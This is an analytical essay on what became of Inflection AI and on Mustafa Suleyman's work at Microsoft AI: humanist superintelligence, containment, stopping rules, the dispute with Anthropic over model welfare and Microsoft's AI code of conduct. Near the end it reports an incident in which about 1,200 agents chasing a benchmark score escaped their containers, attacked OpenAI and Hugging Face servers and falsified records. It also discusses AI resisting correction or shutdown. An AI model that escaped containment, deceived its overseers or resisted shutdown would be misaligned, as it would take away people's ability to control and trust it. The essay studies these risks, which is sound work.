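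Paying for the next generation of models would have been harder. Reflection AI, an independent lab that develops open models, agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026). At that rate, all the money Inflection raised would have lasted about ten months. Prices and ambitions were lower in 2024, but a lab that wanted to keep up would still have needed a large income or investors willing to keep funding it.

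Anthropic had been selling businesses access to its models since 2023, and it had billions in investment from Amazon and Google, which sell cloud computing. Inflection had Microsoft's backing, but its main product was free. Paying customers seem to be the most important commercial difference between the two labs. They also make a lab easier to fund, because investors can see how they might earn their money back. But they do not guarantee independence, since Windsurf sold its coding tool to businesses and its chief executive still left.

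The remaining factor is the founders' own choice, which is easy to underrate. Inflection still had money when its team left. Nine months later its new chief executive, Sean White, told Hays that it had "plenty of runway" from the 2023 round and was not raising more. This shows that Inflection was not forced to close, but not that it could have afforded its original plan, because a company spends far less once it stops training frontier models. Suleyman and Simonyan could have stayed and sold models to businesses, as White went on to do, but they preferred to build consumer AI with Microsoft's money.

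New labs can still raise large sums, but early funding is poor evidence that a lab will last. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was valued at $12 billion when it released its first model for broad use in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026). Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation with 43 staff, according to a Financial Times report listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page. Inflection raised more than Discovery Loop has, and its team was gone nine months after its last funding round.

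Independence is also a matter of degree. Anthropic controls its own models and staff but depends for computing power on much larger companies, some of which compete with it. Inflection's case suggests that a lab is vulnerable if it has expensive ambitions, little revenue, and founders who can do the same work elsewhere with someone else's money. It does not show that independent labs in general cannot last.

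### Inflection under Sean White

White, a former research chief at Mozilla, took over on the day of the announcement. Inflection had its technology and its remaining money, but almost no staff. One person told Hays that it was just White and the chief legal officer "staring at each other".

Inflection had promised no immediate changes to Pi, but in August 2024 it limited how many messages free users could send, to save computing power for its business products. It also let them export their data, which made leaving Pi easier. That October it launched Inflection 3.0 and a product for businesses, and opened its models to the developers who had been on a waiting list since March. It promoted the models' conversational ability and their privacy, which came from letting customers run them on their own computers and keep their data there. Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering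 with New Inflection 3.0 Models* describes a partnership with UiPath, which makes software for automating office work.

By December 2024 Inflection had about 70 employees again, after three acquisitions. The only customer White would name to Hays was Intel. In March 2025 he told Tech Brew (*Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*) that hundreds of people were paying to use the models through Inflection's developer service, and that a wealth management firm was using them privately. This suggested some demand, but hardly enough to fund a frontier lab.

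White said Inflection would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips, and called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence "a distraction for us". The company was still making models, including some larger than its old ones, and White argued that it retained know-how about training large models that many bigger companies lacked. That is doubtful, because the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that the know-how had gone to Microsoft with the team, and that Inflection's new staff had needed help from the old staff during the transition. In *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot*, Inflection's technology chief, Mittal (2025), acknowledged that the company had to build a new team to extend the previous team's work.

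White also kept Pi free, partly to honour Inflection's public benefit status and partly because the company could learn from how people used it. He told Hays about a man in India who had had suicidal thoughts and said he felt much better after talking to Pi. This is one user's account, passed on by the chief executive. Inflection's promised research on AI companionship would have been better evidence of whether Pi helps people.

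A small company can still do well after a deal like this. Cognition, which bought what remained of Windsurf, raised more than $2 billion at a $48 billion valuation in 2026, according to Parekh's *'Coming from Behind'* (2026). But Cognition already had a successful coding agent, whereas Inflection had to find a new business for what was left. The best public guide to its current work is its undated research page, *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence*. Inflection calls itself "one of the original frontier LLM creators" and lists work on voice, conversations with several users, and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), none of which requires training a new frontier model.

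## What Suleyman took to Microsoft

By the spring of 2024, most of the people who had written and worked under Inflection's safety policy were at Microsoft. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. The division ran Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Copilot, as well as the Bing search engine and Edge browser. Suleyman now had far more users than Pi had had, but less freedom to train large models.

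### The cap on Microsoft's models

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's partnership agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Inflection had planned to scale up a hundredfold, but his team had now joined a company that had given up the right to try. Microsoft AI's modest output in its first 18 months is therefore not evidence that Suleyman had become more cautious. The division released its first large in-house language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, having trained it on about 15,000 H100s, three times as many as Inflection had used for Inflection-2.

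In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement to let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners. On 6 November, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Simonyan and other senior researchers would shift their focus to the team.

Suleyman's job narrowed in 2026. In March, Microsoft put another executive, Jacob Andreou, in charge of the consumer and business versions of Copilot, and Suleyman concentrated on models. By August the Superintelligence team also had a new leader, Ali Farhadi, who had run the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research lab. Farhadi told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that the team's long-term mission was self-sufficiency. The interview also covered building frontier models and tuning them for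 particular industries. Suleyman is still chief executive of Microsoft AI, but other people now run both the chatbot and the team he founded, so it is harder to credit him personally with what they do.

Microsoft showed its in-house models at its Build conference in June 2026. The current range includes MAI-Thinking-1 for complex reasoning, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash for programming, and others for images, speech and transcription. In 2023 Suleyman argued that Pi was a little safer because it couldn't do things like write code. His division now makes a coding model that can work as an agent inside GitHub Copilot.

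### Humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described the new team's purpose. He defined superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks, and said he wanted to build a different kind that is "subordinate" and "controllable" and always works in the service of people. It would focus on particular fields and have real limits on its autonomy. He expected a set of specialised systems to be easier to contain and align than one system designed to outperform humans at everything.

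His main example was medicine. Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20%. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, so the gap would be smaller in a hospital. The example also doesn't support the safety argument very well, because MAI-DxO coordinates general-purpose language models and got its best result with OpenAI's o3. Microsoft had specialised the application, but o3 kept all its other capabilities. To get the safety benefits Suleyman describes, a developer would have to limit the model itself.

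Microsoft has not clearly chosen to give up capability for control. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quoted Suleyman as saying that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". But a year later Microsoft AI was advertising "a roadmap to build the world's most powerful AI models" to recruits. A lab could in principle build the most powerful models and keep them under the tightest control, but if it gave up capability for control, its models could be the most powerful only if its competitors gave up even more.

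Suleyman took the word "containment" to Microsoft from *The Coming Wave*, along with much of the book's argument. He still thinks that developers are responsible for what they release, that companies and governments have to coordinate, and that commercial pressure works against caution. In an interview with Shehadi (2025), *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*, he repeated his call for limits that keep AI under human control.

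Suleyman's main fear has changed, though. In 2023 he worried more about misuse than about AI escaping human control, which he thought was about a decade off. The 2025 essay begins with loss of control. He writes that a superintelligence that keeps improving itself would have to be contained "constantly, in perpetuity", and that "bad actors" would be a further problem. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. This concern is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that a big training run was safe as long as the company kept the model to itself, because a system that could escape would be dangerous before anyone released it.

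He has also changed his mind about what to build. "We're not an AGI company", he said of Inflection, and two years later he was leading a team with superintelligence in its name. He changed course partly, perhaps, because he now expects very capable AI sooner. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, reports that Suleyman expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. That forecast, and his lack of a reassuring answer on control, could be a reason to stop, but Suleyman decided to build a more limited version instead. He concedes that less safe systems may develop faster, and wants companies and governments to coordinate in response, which they don't yet do on anything like the scale he has in mind.

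### The promise to stop

In December 2025, Suleyman promised that Microsoft would stop work on an AI system that threatened people, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. Inflection had never made such a strong promise. In its 2023 policy, it promised only not to launch a model that failed its safety tests.

To keep such a promise, a company has to decide in advance what counts as a threat and who can stop the work. A month earlier, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman had raised the second point himself, asking how certain developers could be that they wouldn't lose control, "And who makes that assessment?" He didn't answer, and he didn't name any ability or test result that would make the Superintelligence team stop. Inflection had left the same gap in 2023.

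Microsoft published its company-wide Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025 and updated it a year later. The original version covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting with advanced autonomy. Microsoft's staff test models for these abilities and rate each model's risk from low to critical. A model rated high or critical needs extra protections, and the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy it. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't adequately reduce.

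This is much closer to a usable stopping rule than Suleyman's promise, because it specifies which abilities matter and who decides. Its weakness is that Microsoft's executives apply it to their own company's models, and a rating of "high" still involves judgement.

Microsoft had agreed to produce a framework under the Seoul commitments and would very probably have written it even if it had never hired Suleyman. The fact that the framework appeared after Inflection's former staff arrived is not enough reason to credit them with it.

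### From Pi to Copilot

Inflection's influence is easiest to see in Copilot's manner. TelecomTalk quotes a description of Copilot as remembering "not just what you said, but who you are" and being there for users who want to unload after a hard day. Suleyman had promoted Pi in nearly the same terms. In his 2025 essay, he also promises "an AI companion for everyone" that shares the mental load, gets things done and pushes back when doing so serves the user. This is roughly Pi plus the "Chief of Staff" phase that Inflection never launched.

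Other companies were making their chatbots warmer and giving them memory, so Copilot might have changed in the same way under someone else. But Suleyman was in charge of it and had built a company on the idea, and the resemblance is close. The case for his influence is stronger here than in Microsoft's safety rules.

It also fits poorly with a warning he gave in August 2025, in an essay about "seemingly conscious AI", his term for AI that imitates consciousness so well that people believe it is conscious. The Decoder reported that he thought developers could build it within two to three years, using technology that already existed or soon would. He worried that many people would believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights, model welfare and even AI citizenship. He wanted developers to build AI "for people; not to be a digital person" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The AI he wanted would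 present itself only as an AI, and would not claim to feel shame or jealousy or appeal to people's empathy by saying that it suffered.

Suleyman called the arrival of seemingly conscious AI "inevitable and unwelcome". The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that it was unwelcome but called it a design choice that companies could avoid. Fortune (2025), which reported the exchange, observed that companies have a commercial motive to build some of the features Suleyman was warning about, and used his work at Microsoft as the example. Suleyman's essay lists an empathetic personality and a memory among the ingredients of seemingly conscious AI, and Pi had both, as Copilot does now.

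Suleyman can defend himself by distinguishing between an AI that responds to a person's feelings and an AI that claims feelings of its own. Pi could ask about someone's deadlines without pretending to be anxious about them. That distinction seems right, and a rule against claiming to suffer is easy to state, but it may not prevent the illusion. People may become attached to a chatbot because it is kind and remembers them, whatever it says about its inner life.

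### The dispute with Anthropic

By September 2026 Suleyman was also treating the problem as a design choice and blaming Anthropic for making it. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution, published that January. In it, Anthropic says it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, but thinks the question is live enough to justify caution. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, called this a disastrous way to develop AI.

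Suleyman accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning. The company trains Claude on text that expresses uncertainty about Claude's moral status, Claude repeats the uncertainty, and its developers and users take the answer as a sign that it may have moral status. He also objects that Anthropic encourages human-like qualities, including curiosity about its own existence, so Claude naturally behaves as though it had a self. He thinks consciousness is very likely biological, because living things have to keep themselves alive and feelings may have evolved to help them do it, whereas a language model has no body to maintain.

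Suleyman is right that Claude's answers about its own consciousness are poor evidence, and Anthropic agrees. The constitution says that the company does not treat these answers as evidence of consciousness, because Claude's training data, which includes the constitution, could have produced them. The charge of circularity is fairer as a warning that users may find a fluent first-person answer persuasive. The same circularity would apply if Microsoft trained a model to deny having experiences, so its denials wouldn't be evidence either.

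Suleyman opens the essay by stating flatly that AIs are not conscious, but the biological argument better supports doubt. He acknowledges that the science is unsettled and, citing Seth, that consciousness "may" arise only in living systems. Anthropic's uncertainty fits the state of the science better than his conclusion does. Whether Anthropic should teach that uncertainty to Claude is a separate decision, and the one Suleyman most wants to change.

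Suleyman's best argument on that decision is about control, and it doesn't depend on knowing whether AI can be conscious. He says an AI that believes it has rights may resist people who try to correct it or switch it off. He illustrates the danger with an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to score as high as they could on a benchmark, broke out of their separate containers. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had built, attacked the servers of OpenAI and Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), and falsified records to hide what they had done. Suleyman asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that their creators had unjustly imprisoned them.

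The incident shows that the danger is real, but it only weakly supports his point. By his own account, the agents were pursuing a score. They deceived people and escaped without any grievance about their rights, so a developer that removed every mention of welfare from its training would still have this problem. An AI's belief in its own rights might make its behaviour worse, as he says, or it might make little difference.

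Anthropic has tried to prevent the outcome Suleyman fears. Its constitution says Claude can act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Suleyman dislikes the phrase because he thinks it carries too much legal and historical meaning. But the constitution also tells Claude not to express disagreement by deceiving people, sabotaging work or resisting shutdown, and it generally puts human oversight ahead of Claude's other values. So the two sides want much the same behaviour. Anthropic is betting that a model will behave this way more reliably if its developer is open about the uncertainty over its moral status, while Suleyman thinks that openness will make the behaviour less reliable. One way to test this would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the passages on moral status and compare how often they resist correction.

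Neither side has changed its position since. In October Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. *Anthropic's Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* (Harkness, 2026) criticised the rule on grounds close to Suleyman's. Suleyman repeated his own criticism in a podcast interview, which TechSpot covered in December in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*.

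Microsoft has financial interests on both sides of this dispute. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, and that Suleyman said in June that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays for Anthropic's models. He would benefit if customers came to distrust Claude. But he had been making the general argument since August 2025, before the constitution came out, so he is unlikely to have invented it to win business.

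### The code of conduct

Two days before the essay, Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, published the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft describing how its in-house models should behave. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The division opened a six-week public consultation and said it would use the revised code to guide models from 2027.

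*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the rules. Some are red lines that neither users nor the businesses deploying a model can override. The model must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, produce malicious deepfakes, or deceive people to escape oversight. It must not resist when authorised people correct it, modify it or shut it down completely. The code takes precedence over users' preferences, and a model should ignore attempts to change its rules through web pages or other outside material.

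Other rules are about agents. A model must stay within the task its operator set and must not expand its own goals. If it delegates work to other AI systems, they must follow safety limits at least as strict as its own and obey instructions to shut down. It must also keep its reasoning visible. These rules address the kind of behaviour in the 1,200-agent incident much more directly than a rule about consciousness would.

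Little of this comes from Inflection's 2023 policy, which was mainly about what the company's staff would do, whereas the new code is about what the model should do. Pi also had no delegated agents to control. Anthropic had published a broadly similar document eight months earlier. The code does carry over Suleyman's insistence that AI should stay subordinate to people, a position he had argued for in *The Coming Wave* and made the centre of humanist superintelligence.

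Microsoft also had plenty of its own safety machinery for the division to work within:

| Measure | Date | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Responsible AI | 2019 | Microsoft, five years before it hired Suleyman |
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Microsoft, which signed separately from Inflection |
| Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025, updated February 2026 | Microsoft as a whole, following the Seoul commitments |
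| Humanist superintelligence | November 2025 | Suleyman |
| Humanist AI Code of Conduct | September 2026, in draft | Microsoft AI, Suleyman's division |

The statements of purpose and the rules for models can be traced to Suleyman, but the procedures that assign people to test a model and decide whether to release it came from elsewhere in Microsoft. The two could reinforce each other if Microsoft tested its models against the code, published the results and treated a serious failure, such as resisting shutdown, as a reason to pause under the framework. MAI-Thinking-1 and the other models released so far came out before the code takes effect, so its first real test will be the models that Microsoft trains in 2027.
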